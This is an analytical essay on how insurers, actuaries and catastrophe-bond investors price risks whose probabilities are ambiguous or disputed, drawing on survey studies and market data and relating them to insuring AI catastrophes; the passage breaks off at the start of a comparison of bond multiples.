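# Pricing catastrophe risk without loss data: how insurers charge for ambiguity, and what that means for AI

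## What a premium contains and what ambiguity means

An insurer takes on another party's possible losses in return for a fee, the premium. For common losses such as car accidents, it can work out the premium largely from its own claims records. For catastrophes, which are rare events that cause very large losses, there are few records, so insurers rely on computer models and expert judgement instead. Catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence (AI) are an extreme case because no insurer has a claims record for an AI system that disables a national power grid or helps someone release a pathogen, and experts' estimates of the probability of such events differ by orders of magnitude.

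Insurers usually charge more when the probability of a loss is disputed than when it is agreed, even if the average loss is the same. How much they add is a separate question from how much a premium setter should add, whether that is an insurer, a government agency or a panel of experts, because what insurers charge may be a habit with no good reason behind it.

### The parts of a premium

Suppose a house faces one possible loss of $100,000, and everyone agrees that its probability is 1% a year. The expected loss is the probability of each possible loss times its size, added up over all possible losses. Here there is only one, so the expected loss is $1,000 a year. An insurer that charged exactly $1,000 would roughly break even over many houses and many years, but it would have nothing left to pay its staff or the investors whose money backs the policies. Anything it adds to the expected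 loss is called a load.

Part of the load pays for expenses such as salaries, marketing, commissions and the cost of assessing claims. The premium before expenses and commissions is the pure premium, the price of bearing the risk itself. *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011), a survey of American insurers, is the source of the $100,000 house example. Its "pure premium" excludes both expenses and the cost of capital, whereas the pure premium here includes the cost of capital.

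Capital is the money an insurer holds so that it can still pay claims in a very bad year. Investors could earn a return on that money elsewhere, so they want a return on it here, and policyholders pay for it through the capital load. Dietz and Niehörster (2020), in *Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance*, write the price of a contract as:

premium = expected loss + cost of capital × extra capital the contract requires

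In symbols, the premium before expenses is p = L + y(Z′ − Z). L is the expected loss, y is the yearly return that investors require, Z is the capital the insurer needs for its existing contracts, and Z′ is the capital it needs after adding the new one.

The insurer's capital, Z, is the smallest sum that satisfies a ruin constraint, a rule that its chance of insolvency stay below a set level. Dietz and Niehörster use a level of 1 in 200 a year and a cost of capital of 10%. The constraint may come from the insurer's own managers, who worry about its credit rating, or from a regulator. Dietz and Walker (2016), in *Ambiguity and insurance*, give the European Union's Solvency II directive as an example of a regulatory constraint. They derive the same formula by assuming that the insurer maximises expected profit subject to the constraint. In their model, without the constraint there would be no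 capital load, and the competitive price would be just the expected loss, in which they include administrative costs.

How large the load is depends heavily on whether losses arrive together. Suppose the insurer covers 1,000 of these houses and nothing else. If the losses are independent, as house fires more or less are, it should expect ten claims a year, and the chance of more than 19 is below 1 in 200. It therefore needs $1.9 million of capital. At 10% that costs $190,000 a year, or $190 a house, and the pure premium is $1,190. Now suppose the danger is a flood that damages either all 1,000 houses or none, again with an agreed probability of 1%. The insurer needs $100 million, the capital load is $10,000 a house, and the pure premium is $11,000. (This is a simplification: it ignores the help that the premiums themselves would give in paying claims.)

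In both cases the expected loss is $1,000 and nobody disputes the probability, yet the loss multiple (the premium divided by the expected loss) rises from about 1.2 to 11. A high multiple on catastrophe cover therefore doesn't prove that the insurer is charging for disputed probabilities. Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, treats correlated losses and poor knowledge as separate problems that both raise the price. They are hard to tell apart in practice because events that hit everyone at once also tend to be rare and poorly understood.

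### Ellsberg's urns

Ambiguity is uncertainty about the probability itself, rather than about the outcome when the probability is known. The standard illustration comes from Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), which set out to describe situations in which reasonable people do not behave as if they had definite probabilities in mind.

Two urns each hold 100 balls. Urn I contains red and black balls in an unknown ratio, anywhere from no red balls to 100. Urn II contains exactly 50 of each. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Most people don't care which colour they bet on within either urn, but most would rather draw from Urn II than Urn I, whether the bet is on red or black.

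No set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring Urn II for red suggests that you think red is less likely in Urn I than in Urn II, so less than 50%. Black must then be more than 50% likely in Urn I, so you should prefer Urn I for black. People who choose Urn II both times show ambiguity aversion, which is a preference for a known probability over an uncertain one with the same average. Ellsberg reported that after seeing a sample of two balls from Urn I, one red and one black, people were somewhat less reluctant to draw from it but would still pay much less for it than for Urn II.

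The evidence in the paper was informal. Ellsberg had put the choices to colleagues and seminar audiences, and he said that controlled experiments were needed. A small minority preferred the unknown urn. The result was hard to dismiss because several of the people who kept to their choices after seeing the contradiction were decision theorists. One of them was L. J. Savage, whose axioms of rational choice rule out this pattern.

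Ellsberg described ambiguity as depending on "the amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity' of information". Because unanimity is included, an insurer can face high ambiguity even with plenty of information, if the experts who have studied it disagree.

In their survey, Cabantous and colleagues gave insurers forecasts from two risk-modelling firms. In the unambiguous case, both firms put the probability of a $100,000 loss at 1%. In the imprecise case, both gave the same range, 0.5% to 2%, so they agreed with each other but could not narrow the figure down. In the conflicting case, one firm was sure the probability was 0.5% and the other was sure it was 2%, so at least one of them had to be wrong.

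The 1% used in the unambiguous case is the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2% (the square root of their product). An insurer that thinks either firm equally likely to be right should instead use the ordinary average, 1.25%, which makes its expected loss $1,250. (The paper's text prints $1,125 at one point, but its footnote gives 1.25%.) Such an insurer would charge a quarter more in the ambiguous cases even if it didn't dislike ambiguity, so some of the extra that insurers charge in surveys may come from this averaging.

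### What a record without losses leaves open

The absence of any AI catastrophe so far is useful data, but it supports only limited conclusions. If the yearly probability of a loss is p, and the years are independent and comparable, the chance of going n years without a loss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. This value is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n, an approximation statisticians call the Rule of Three.

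The bound is 26% after ten loss-free years and about 3% after a hundred. A premium setter would need about 600 comparable loss-free years to lower it to 1 in 200, the level in the ruin constraint above.

The bound is also only an upper limit, not an estimate of p, and probabilities far below it fit the loss-free record better. Calculating an expected loss from that record requires a prior, a judgement about which values of p were plausible before the data came in. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much the result depends on the prior. Statisticians have several standard priors meant to express no opinion, and the choice among them rarely matters with plenty of data but matters a great deal when no events have been observed. After ten loss-free years, a prior that treats every value of p as equally likely gives an average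 probability of 8.3%, or an expected loss of $8,300 on the $100,000 house. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 4.5%, or about $4,500, and a third gives zero.

Winkler and colleagues think all of these are poor choices for rare events, since each places half its weight on probabilities above 50%. They prefer to use background knowledge. One of their examples is a new contrast agent for X-rays that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The Rule of Three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But the old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a prior built around that figure lowers the average probability to 0.022%. They also warn against using the upper bound in later calculations out of caution. That seems right for setting premiums, because the expected loss depends on the average probability, and using the upper bound instead adds an undisclosed load.

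All this assumes that the years are comparable, and insurers have gone badly wrong by assuming so. Dietz and Niehörster describe how several insurers and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) failed after Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in August 1992. They had priced their cover on the losses of the previous two decades, which were quiet, with 1.5 intense Atlantic hurricanes a year against an average of 2.2 since 1944. The value of the insured property was also changing. Bradley makes the general point that the past is a poor guide when claims are sparse and conditions are changing. He is writing about hurricanes, for which the standard American database holds around 300 storms.

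The probability of a loss is much harder to estimate for AI. A year in which people mostly used AI to draft text is weak evidence about a year in which AI systems operate other software, spend money and work unattended. The risk could rise or fall, since safeguards may improve too, but either way the older years are no longer comparable. If only the latest year is comparable, n is 1 and the upper bound is 95%. Counting deployments instead of years would not solve this, even though n would be enormous, because the rule needs independent trials and thousands of copies of one model share the same flaws. Insurers also have no similar product with a long record, as there was with the old contrast agent, on which to base a prior. They have to estimate the probability from risk models and expert judgement, and the experts disagree.

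### Three charges under one name

When an insurer raises its price because the probability is uncertain, the increase can reflect three things: a higher average probability, more capital, and a dislike of not knowing the probability. People tend to call the whole increase an ambiguity charge. The example of the 1,000 houses helps to separate the three. The table is based on the same 1-in-200 ruin constraint and 10% cost of capital, and on the assumption that losses are independent once the probability is given.

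| What the insurer has to go on | Expected loss per house | Capital for all 1,000 | Capital load per house | Pure premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed probability of 1% | $1,000 | $1.9 million | $190 | $1,190 |
| Agreed probability of 1.25% | $1,250 | $2.2 million | $220 | $1,470 |
| Either 0.5% or 2%, equally likely | $1,250 | $3.1 million | $310 | $1,560 |
| Same, with capital set on 2% alone | $1,250 | $3.2 million | $320 | $1,570 |

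The premium rises from $1,190 to $1,470 because the average probability is higher. Ambiguity as such adds nothing to this increase, since the insurer would charge the same $1,470 if everyone agreed that the probability was 1.25%.

The next $90 is for capital. If the true probability is 2%, it is 2% for every house, so uncertainty about the probability makes otherwise independent losses correlated and a very bad year more likely. An insurer indifferent to ambiguity would still have to hold this capital to satisfy the ruin constraint. Dietz and Niehörster credit Berger and Kunreuther (1994) with showing that ambiguity can raise premiums through this kind of correlation.

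Anything the insurer charges above $1,560 reflects its dislike of ambiguity. It might multiply the premium by some factor, or it might hold more capital, as in the model that Dietz and Niehörster use. In that model, an ambiguity-averse insurer gives extra weight to the higher estimates of its chance of ruin, but its expected loss stays at the average. In the table, the extra capital adds only $10 to the premium.

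The ambiguity load is the amount an insurer charges beyond what it would charge for the same expected loss if the probability were agreed. It covers the extra capital and the insurer's dislike of ambiguity, but not any increase in the estimate of the average loss. For the 1,000 houses, the load starts at $90.

It can be larger. In the earlier example of a flood that damages every house or none, suppose one expert puts the yearly probability at 0.1% and another at 0.8%. The average is 0.45%, so the expected loss is $450 a house. An insurer that uses the average is within its 1 in 200 limit on the chance of ruin even without capital, so it holds none and charges $450. An insurer that sets its capital by the 0.8% estimate needs the full $100 million and charges $10,450. Real losses are rarely all or nothing, so the jump would usually be smaller. But estimates for AI catastrophes spread over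 orders of magnitude, so some will probably fall on each side of whatever ruin level the premium setter has chosen. The rule for weighing the estimates can then affect the price more than the expected loss does.

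## What actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers charge when probabilities are uncertain

Most of the direct evidence on how insurers price ambiguity comes from questionnaires. Researchers describe an imaginary risk to insurance pricing professionals, tell them in some cases that experts agree on its probability and in others that experts disagree, and compare the premiums they set. A weakness of this method is that respondents don't lose money or customers if they name an unrealistic price. *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1992) still used it because real contracts that differ only in ambiguity are hard to find.

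The respondents do different jobs. Actuaries calculate premiums and recommend them to underwriters, who decide whether to sell the policy and at what final price. Reinsurance underwriters make the same decisions about the cover that insurers themselves buy.

### The warranty survey

In earlier experiments by Hogarth and Kunreuther, actuaries and other economically sophisticated people priced insurance as buyers or sellers. Both buyers and sellers disliked ambiguity when the loss was unlikely. This dislike weakened as the loss became more likely, and at high probabilities buyers preferred ambiguity, so they would pay less for insurance when the probability was uncertain than when it was known.

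For the 1992 paper they sent a questionnaire to the 1,165 members of the Casualty Actuarial Society in North America and received 469 replies, from actuaries with an average of almost 14 years in the profession. The questionnaire asked each actuary to advise a computer maker on the price of a one-year warranty covering one component, which could fail at most once and would cost $100 to repair. Each had to name the lowest premium per computer, before expenses, that they would recommend.

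Each actuary priced one of 24 versions of the warranty. The probability of failure was 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and the company expected to sell either 10,000 or 100,000 computers. Failures were either independent or perfectly correlated. In the correlated case, a manufacturing flaw would break the part in every computer or in none. The experts either agreed on the probability or disagreed considerably. Where they disagreed, the questionnaire still included a figure, labelled "your best estimate", with a warning not to feel at all confident in it.

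The perfectly correlated versions are the most informative. Under expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, a cautious insurer may charge more for ambiguity when failures are independent. As with the 1,000 houses, doubt about a shared probability makes a very bad year more likely. But when all the computers fail together or not at all, there are only two possible outcomes, and only the average probability matters. If that average is 1% whether or not the experts agree, the theory predicts the same premium in both cases, so a higher premium when they disagree is a sign of ambiguity aversion.

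The actuaries did charge more. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, report their answers as coverage per premium dollar, which is the loss covered divided by the premium. If the probability is 1%, a premium equal to the expected loss buys $100 of cover for each dollar, and a lower figure means dearer insurance. These are the medians for 100,000 computers:

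| Coverage per premium dollar | Probability 0.1% | Probability 1% | Probability 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the premium equalled the expected loss | $1,000 | $100 | $10 |
| Independent failures, experts agree | $909 | $95 | $10 |
| Independent failures, experts disagree | $200 | $50 | $8 |
| Perfectly correlated failures, experts agree | $1,000 | $82 | $8 |
| Perfectly correlated failures, experts disagree | $100 | $9 | $4 |

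When failures are perfectly correlated and the probability is 1%, a dollar of premium buys $82 of coverage if the experts agree and $9 if they don't. Disagreement therefore raises the price of the warranty from $1.22 to $11.11 per computer. The higher price would equal the expected loss only if the true probability were 11.1%.

The need for capital does not explain this jump. An insurer that must limit its chance of ruin to 1 in 200, and that faces an all-or-nothing loss with an agreed probability of 1%, must already hold enough to pay every claim. It would not need more if experts disagreed about the probability. Actuaries who were considering capital should have charged for it in both versions.

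However, the fall from $82 to $9, one of the most dramatic results in the survey, rests on the answers of only 14 to 22 actuaries per version. Hogarth and Kunreuther also give averages, expressed as the expected loss as a share of the price. For the same version of the warranty, that share falls from 60% to 20%, so the price roughly triples, compared with a ninefold rise based on the medians. With 10,000 computers instead of 100,000, the share falls only from 51% to 40%, so the price rises by a little over a quarter.

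The averages over all the versions are more reliable. When failures were independent, the expected loss made up 85% of the price if the experts agreed and 56% if they disagreed. When failures were perfectly correlated, the shares were 60% and 36%. Ambiguity therefore raised prices by roughly half for independent failures and two thirds for perfectly correlated ones. Both effects were far too large to be due to chance.

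### How the actuaries reached their prices

Some actuaries wrote their reasoning on the questionnaire without being asked. Hogarth and Kunreuther found comments on 89 forms and could classify 70. Twenty actuaries gave the expected loss as their price. Thirty calculated or mentioned the expected loss, then named a higher price without explaining the difference. Fifteen multiplied the expected loss by a factor, and five added to it a fraction of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the losses might vary.

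One of the actuaries who used a factor priced two risks of losing $100,000, each with a probability of 35%. For the version with agreement, the actuary wrote "100,000 x .35 x 1.0", which gives a premium of $35,000. For the ambiguous version, the actuary used a multiplier of 1.25, labelled "Conf factor" (presumably a confidence factor), which raised the premium to $43,750. Another actuary multiplied the expected loss by 100/70 when the ambiguous probability was 1%, and by 100/80 when it was 65%. A third priced the warranty at an ambiguous probability of 0.1%, charging 12 cents for an expected loss of 10 cents, and wrote "want 20% hedge".

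None of these notes explains why the factor is 1.25 rather than 1.1 or 2. The actuaries' training had not taught them how to choose it. The standard method sets the premium at (1 + α) times the expected loss, where α reflects the ambiguity. Hogarth and Kunreuther found no discussion in the actuarial literature of how to choose α, and little guidance on the standard deviation method. One actuary who used the standard deviation method set the load with the words "Select 10%".

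So at least some professionals charge for ambiguity by applying a round number they haven't derived from anything. That is evidence about how they work, but a better argument might still lead to a similar number. Nor do the factors that Hogarth and Kunreuther quote explain the biggest charges, because none would come close to raising $1.22 to $11.11. Several other actuaries complained that the questionnaire didn't state how much the company could afford to lose, which an insurer needs to know to apply a ruin constraint.

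Psychologists had already proposed a formula for this kind of adjustment. Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth developed it in the mid-1980s, and Einhorn and Hogarth, in *Ambiguity and Uncertainty in Probabilistic Inference*, describe the general idea: people start from some initial probability, the anchor, and then adjust it by imagining other values it might take. Hogarth (1988), in *Ambiguity and Competitive Decision Making*, sets the formula out as:

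S(p) = p + θ(1 − p − p^β)

Here p is the anchor, such as the experts' best estimate, and S(p) is the weight the person finally gives to the event. The parameter θ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how ambiguous the probability seems. If θ is zero, S(p) equals p. The upward adjustment is θ(1 − p), which is large when p is small because there are many higher values to imagine. The downward adjustment is θp^β, where the exponent β reflects the person's attitude. At β = 1 people give equal weight to values above and below the anchor. A β above 1 shrinks the downward adjustment, as you would expect from a cautious person thinking about losses.

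Suppose θ is 0.1 and β is 1. An anchor of 1% becomes 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.98, or 10.8%. An anchor of 50% stays at 50%, and one of 90% falls to 82%. The formula fits the pattern in the earlier experiments, where people disliked ambiguity about unlikely losses and minded it less, or even liked it, for likely ones. The 10.8% is also close to the 11.1% implied by the actuaries' median price for a perfectly correlated failure.

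That match is less impressive than it looks. With the same θ, the formula turns an anchor of 0.1% into 10.1%, but the actuaries' median price at 0.1% implies a probability of only 1%. To reproduce the three medians for perfectly correlated failures, θ would have to be about 0.01 at the lowest probability, 0.10 at the middle one and 0.19 at the highest, although the experts' disagreement was the same in all three. (This treats the whole premium as a distorted probability, which is generous to the formula, since some of it is ordinary caution about a large loss.)

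The formula would also be a strange rule for pricing very rare events. As p approaches zero, S(p) approaches θ, so the price levels off. With θ at 0.1, cover against an AI catastrophe would cost about 10% of the insured loss whether the best estimate of its probability was one in ten thousand or one in a million. Hogarth says explicitly that the formula describes how people behave and is not advice on how they should.

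### Underwriters and reinsurers

Actuaries recommend prices, but underwriters set the final terms, so Kunreuther and colleagues surveyed underwriters too. They sent questionnaires to underwriters at 190 randomly chosen insurance companies and got 171 back from 43 of the companies, a response rate of 19%. The risks were an earthquake that damages a factory, a leak from an underground tank of toxic chemicals, and an unnamed peril for comparison. The results below are for a 1% probability of a $1 million loss. Between 23 and 32 underwriters priced each risk at those values.

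The underwriters priced each risk four times, once for each combination of probability and loss. Experts either agreed on the probability or disagreed widely around a best estimate of 1%. The loss was either known to be $1 million or uncertain, with a best estimate of $1 million and a range from nothing to $2 million. The reinsurance survey used the same design with a probability of 0.5%, but the reinsurers priced a layer of excess cover, which pays only for the part of a loss above a set amount. The reinsurers' third risk was a defective batch of a product.

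| Average coverage per premium dollar | If premium equalled expected loss | Agreed probability, known loss | Disputed probability, known loss | Agreed probability, uncertain loss | Both uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriters: unnamed peril | $100 | $63 | $41 | $56 | $37 |
| Underwriters: earthquake | $100 | $51 | $43 | $42 | $34 |
| Underwriters: storage tank | $100 | $57 | $37 | $41 | $31 |
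| Reinsurers: unnamed peril | $200 | $237 | $158 | $162 | $123 |
| Reinsurers: earthquake | $200 | $145 | $115 | $130 | $102 |
| Reinsurers: defective batch | $200 | $118 | $70 | $81 | $59 |

For the storage tank, these figures imply a premium of about $17,500 if the experts agree on the probability and $27,000 if they don't. If the size of the loss is uncertain too, the premium is $32,300. (Kunreuther and colleagues worked these premiums back from average coverage, which gives a lower figure than averaging the premiums directly.)

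The expected loss is $10,000 throughout, so the underwriters added $7,500 even when nothing was in dispute, although the questionnaire told them to leave out expenses, profits and investment returns. Kunreuther and colleagues suspect that the underwriters were thinking about the other policies on their books and the danger of insolvency, contrary to the instructions. Whatever the reason, only $9,500 of the $17,000 they charged above the expected loss when the probability was disputed can be a charge for the dispute.

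Disagreement about the probability raised the underwriters' price by 54% for the tank and the unnamed peril, but by only 19% for the earthquake. Even when told that all the experts agreed, the underwriters charged about a quarter more for the earthquake than for the unnamed peril, perhaps because they didn't fully believe it. If so, that price already included some of the ambiguity load, and the survey understates the load.

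The reinsurers' prices rose by 26% for the earthquake, 50% for the unnamed peril and 69% for the defective batch. This evidence is weaker, though. Kunreuther and colleagues wrote to 1,390 reinsurance and specialist underwriters, essentially the whole American industry, and received 123 usable replies, or 9%. They had promised anonymity, so they couldn't check whether non-respondents would have answered differently. Oddly, when the probability was agreed and the loss was known, coverage for the unnamed peril averaged $237 per dollar of premium, which implies a premium below the expected loss. A few very low prices could have pulled that average up.

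Because so few reinsurers replied, Kunreuther and colleagues added interviews, in which the reinsurers distinguished between kinds of ambiguity. If experts disagreed about the probability, or the risk was unfamiliar, they would probably still write the policy and might charge more. If they suspected that they were missing an important fact, or couldn't judge how good their information was, they tended to refuse at any price. Kunreuther and colleagues think refusal is understandable because of adverse selection: customers who know they are bad risks tend to be the keenest to buy. A developer that wants cover for an AI system will usually know more about the system than the insurer does, so a reinsurer might refuse even if it would accept disagreement among outside experts.

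In the warranty survey, six of the 469 actuaries also said they would not insure the risk at all. All six had been given a version in which the experts disagreed, and for five of them the failures were also perfectly correlated. Separately, Hogarth and Kunreuther asked five actuaries to talk through some scenarios. One was inclined to refuse to insure against an ambiguous 10% chance that every computer would fail, or else to demand a premium "near 100 cents to the dollar", which would leave the customer with almost nothing to gain by insuring.

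A refusal has no premium, so the averages exclude it and understate the reaction to ambiguity. Six refusals are too few to change this survey's results much, but the omission may be more serious in real markets. *The Role of Actuaries and Underwriters in Insuring Ambiguous Risks* (1989) argues, from laboratory experiments with actuaries and a model of how underwriters decide, that ambiguity is why the insurance industry decided not to cover liability for environmental pollution.

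Questionnaires also don't reproduce the conditions in which people set premiums at work. There, an underwriter may add a charge for ambiguity to a premium that already includes one from the actuary, and both have to defend their figures to somebody else. Kunreuther and colleagues cite laboratory research in which people avoided ambiguity more when they expected others to scrutinise their decisions. *Ambiguity and risk taking in organizations*, a response to their paper, also emphasises the organisational and institutional setting in which managers take risks. An anonymous questionnaire removes most of the pressure to defend a figure, so people might charge less for ambiguity than they would at work. But it also removes pressure from competitors, which would tend to make their charges higher.

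### Imprecise and conflicting estimates

Cabantous and colleagues separated imprecise estimates from conflicting ones, which none of these surveys did. They built on an earlier survey of 78 French actuaries, who had charged more for ambiguous probabilities than for agreed ones, and more for conflicting estimates than for imprecise ones.

The American survey has 80 usable responses, collected online in early 2008. About two thirds of the respondents were actuaries. They were less experienced than the people in the warranty survey, and more than three quarters had been in their jobs for five years or less. Trade associations had advertised the questionnaire to their members, so the response rate is unknown. Respondents imagined working for a company that insured 1,000 homes. Each priced one risk with the agreed 1%, one with the imprecise range and one with the conflicting estimates. The three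 risks were fire, flood and hurricanes, and their order and the type of estimate paired with each varied from person to person.

On average across the three hazards, the insurers charged 25% more for imprecise estimates and 30% more for conflicting ones than for agreed estimates. These figures compare geometric means, which Cabantous and colleagues used to limit the influence of a few very high premiums. The small difference between conflict and imprecision could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45), so the American survey didn't confirm the French finding that insurers charge more for conflict than for imprecision.

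For floods and hurricanes, premiums were 8.5% and 13.9% higher when estimates conflicted than when they were imprecise, though neither difference was statistically significant. For fire, premiums were 8.3% lower when estimates conflicted, and that difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). Each group had only about 25 to 30 answers, so all three results are weak evidence.

Cabantous and colleagues theorised that conflict might matter because insurers expect competent advisers to agree, and so take disagreement as a sign that at least one adviser has done a bad job. If the advisers agree on a wide range, according to the theory, insurers blame the difficulty of the task instead. To test this, the researchers asked the respondents to rate the two risk-modelling firms that had supplied the estimates.

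For fire, the answers fit the theory well. All the insurers considered both firms competent when the firms agreed on 1%, but only 60% did when the firms gave conflicting figures. The share who thought at least one firm had not done its work very well rose from 15% to 44%. For flood, the share who considered the firms competent fell from 88% to 76%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. For hurricanes, that share hardly changed, from 66% to 69%.

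The likely reason is that insurers expect more agreement about some hazards than others. They have long claims records for house fires, so two competent firms ought to get the same answer. Hurricane estimates depend on which climate model the firm has chosen. When the two firms agreed on a precise hurricane probability, 52% of the insurers found something unusual, compared with 46% when the firms' estimates conflicted. AI catastrophes are even less like house fires than hurricanes are. A premium setter who knows the field would expect the experts to disagree, and has little reason to treat disagreement as proof of incompetence.

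The theory also does not explain prices well. Conflict damaged the advisers' reputation most when the hazard was fire, yet fire was the only hazard for which insurers charged less for conflict than for imprecision. If doubts about competence pushed premiums up, the effect should have been clearest for fire.

### How much of the increase comes from averaging

The 25% increase has a simpler possible explanation. The ordinary average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, which is 25% higher than their geometric mean of 1%. An insurer that uses the ordinary average in the ambiguous cases, and always charges the same multiple of the expected loss, will therefore charge 25% more.

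Dividing each premium by the expected loss removes this effect. The table shows these ratios for one-year contracts, with all three hazards combined, using the premiums that Cabantous and colleagues report. The arithmetic means are reconstructed from the amounts by which the premiums exceeded the expected loss.

| | Agreed estimate | Imprecise estimates | Conflicting estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
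| Expected loss | $1,000 | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| Geometric mean premium | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |
| Loss multiple | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| Arithmetic mean premium | $1,632 | $2,107 | $2,073 |
| Loss multiple | 1.63 | 1.69 | 1.66 |
| Median premium | $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,925 |
| Loss multiple | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.54 |

The effect of ambiguity almost disappears with either kind of mean. The geometric mean multiple is the same for agreed and imprecise estimates, and only 4% higher for conflicting ones. The respondents also priced a 20-year contract with a fixed annual premium. Its geometric mean multiples are 1.31 for agreed estimates, 1.27 for imprecise ones and 1.30 for conflicting ones, so on average they charged no more for ambiguity.

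When the probability was agreed, the median premium was exactly the expected loss, so at least half of the insurers added nothing. When estimates conflicted, the median was 54% above the expected loss. For floods it was $2,000, the expected loss if the more pessimistic firm is right, so at least half of the insurers pricing that risk charged at least as much as if they had ignored the lower estimate. The means show a smaller proportional increase because a minority charged far more than $1,000 even when the probability was agreed, which raised the baseline.

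The typical insurer in the survey seems to have charged extra when estimates conflicted, but the average premium was barely higher than the averages of the estimates justify. The medians also call for some caution, because people tend to name round figures such as $1,000, $1,500 and $2,000. When answers cluster like that, a few changed answers can shift the median by hundreds of dollars.

Cabantous and colleagues were aware of the problem and ran a second test, in which they subtracted the expected loss from each premium and compared what was left. For the ambiguous cases, their accepted manuscript mistakenly subtracts $1,125, which makes the ambiguity load look larger than it was. The published version subtracts the correct $1,250, and the result is weaker. For one-year contracts, the insurers still added significantly more under ambiguity, but the p-value rose from 0.001 to 0.032 for imprecise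 estimates and from 0.001 to 0.038 for conflicting ones. For 20-year contracts, the difference is no longer significant.

Even the corrected test overstates ambiguity aversion, because it compares loads in dollars. On average, the insurers added $632 to an expected loss of $1,000. The same percentage of $1,250 would be $790. The actual loads were $857 under imprecision and $823 under conflict, which leaves $67 and $33 for ambiguity aversion, or about 5% and 3% of the expected loss. Many of the actuaries in the warranty survey who showed their working multiplied the expected loss by a factor, so a proportional load is a reasonable assumption, though nobody knows whether these insurers used one.

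All of this holds only if the insurers used the ordinary average. If they used the geometric mean as their estimate, the expected loss was $1,000 in every case and the whole 25% to 30% is a charge for ambiguity. The survey had no question about which average they used, and which one they should use is a separate issue about pooling.

The older surveys were less prone to this problem. The warranty questionnaire gave the same probability in both versions and told the actuaries to regard it as their own best estimate. Hogarth and Kunreuther did this so that the two groups would start from the same belief. The underwriters also received a best estimate. An actuary who took the instruction literally had the same expected loss whether or not the experts agreed, so anything charged above that amount was a load.

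But "best estimate" can mean the most likely value or the middle one, as well as the average. These can differ widely when probabilities are small, because the true probability can be at most one percentage point below an estimate of 1% but much further above it. Suppose an underwriter takes "wide disagreement" around 1% to mean that one expert puts the probability at 0.37% and another at 2.7%, a sevenfold difference that many people would not even call wide. The geometric mean is still 1%, but the average is 1.54%, so the expected loss rises by 54%. That would account for the whole increase in the price of cover for the storage tank.

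The largest increases are harder to explain this way. To justify the actuaries' median price of $11.11, the two experts' estimates would have to be about 0.05% and 22%. The actuaries who wrote "conf factor" and "want 20% hedge" were adding something to an expected loss they had already calculated from the stated probability. Those notes are better evidence of a deliberate charge for ambiguity than most of the averages, although they come from only a few people.

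A new survey could distinguish between the two explanations by giving one group an agreed probability of 1.25% and another group conflicting estimates of 0.5% and 2%, then asking everyone to write down the expected loss before naming a premium. The survey could then be repeated with estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand, as someone pricing AI catastrophes faces. Cabantous and colleagues gave their insurers estimates that differed by at most a factor of four.

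## What market prices show, and rival explanations

Catastrophe bonds are a useful check on the surveys because investors can lose money by accepting an unrealistic price, whereas survey respondents lose nothing by naming one. A catastrophe bond is a loan to an insurer that pays investors ordinary interest plus a spread for bearing the risk of a particular disaster. If the disaster happens before the loan is due, the insurer keeps some or all of the money to pay claims. Otherwise, the investors get it back.

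The insurer usually hires a modelling firm to estimate the bond's expected loss as a yearly percentage of the money invested. A bond's loss multiple is its spread divided by its expected loss.

### Why rarer losses have higher multiples

The cost of capital alone would make the multiple rise as the loss becomes rarer. Investors put up the full amount at the start, so a dollar of cover ties up a dollar of capital whether the disaster is likely or remote. According to the *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) from Artemis, a trade news service, new bonds that quarter paid an average of 3.74 percentage points above their expected loss. If investors wanted 3.7 points above expected loss on every bond, the multiple would be 2.2 for an expected loss of 3%, 4.7 for 1% and 38 for 0.1%, even if everyone fully trusted the model.

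Real multiples rise like this. Zhu's *Ambiguity Aversion, Generalized Esscher Transform, And Catastrophe Risk Pricing* lists 32 bonds issued between 1997 and 2000, with multiples from 2.28 to 50. A second list, of bonds outstanding at the end of 2003, includes one with a multiple of 100, because its spread was only 1% a year but its expected loss was 0.01%.

A constant margin isn't the whole story, though. The riskiest bond of the second quarter of 2026, from Hestia Re, had an expected loss of 13.09% and paid 26%, almost 13 points more. Bodoff and Gan (2013), in *An Analysis of the Market Price of Cat Bonds*, found that margins generally rise with the expected loss. They studied 115 bonds issued between 1998 and 2008, each covering a single type of disaster, and described the prices with a straight line:

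spread = constant + multiplier × expected loss

| Disaster covered | Constant | Multiplier | Loss multiple if expected loss is 3% | Loss multiple if expected loss is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US wind | 3.33% | 2.40 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| European wind | 1.61% | 2.49 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| California earthquake | 3.78% | 1.48 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Japanese earthquake | 2.28% | 1.85 | 2.6 | 4.1 |

Lines of this kind explain about 87% of the variation in spreads. The constant is highest for US wind and California earthquakes, where investors already have the most money at risk. Bodoff and Gan interpret the constant as the return that investors require on their capital. The multiplier is harder to interpret. It would be 1 if investors wanted only to recover their expected loss and earn a fixed return.

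### How far multiples have fallen

The average multiple in Zhu's first list is 9.09, while the Artemis average for the second quarter of 2026 is 2.29. The two figures aren't comparable, so the difference doesn't show that investors have lost most of their dislike of ambiguity. Zhu averages the multiples of individual bonds, which lets a few very remote risks dominate. The multiple of 50 is also suspicious. Two of the three bonds American Re issued in November 1999 have the same listed risk, but one pays 8.5% and the other 2.95%, so one of those figures may be a misprint.

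Dividing the average spread by the average expected loss gives a fairer comparison.

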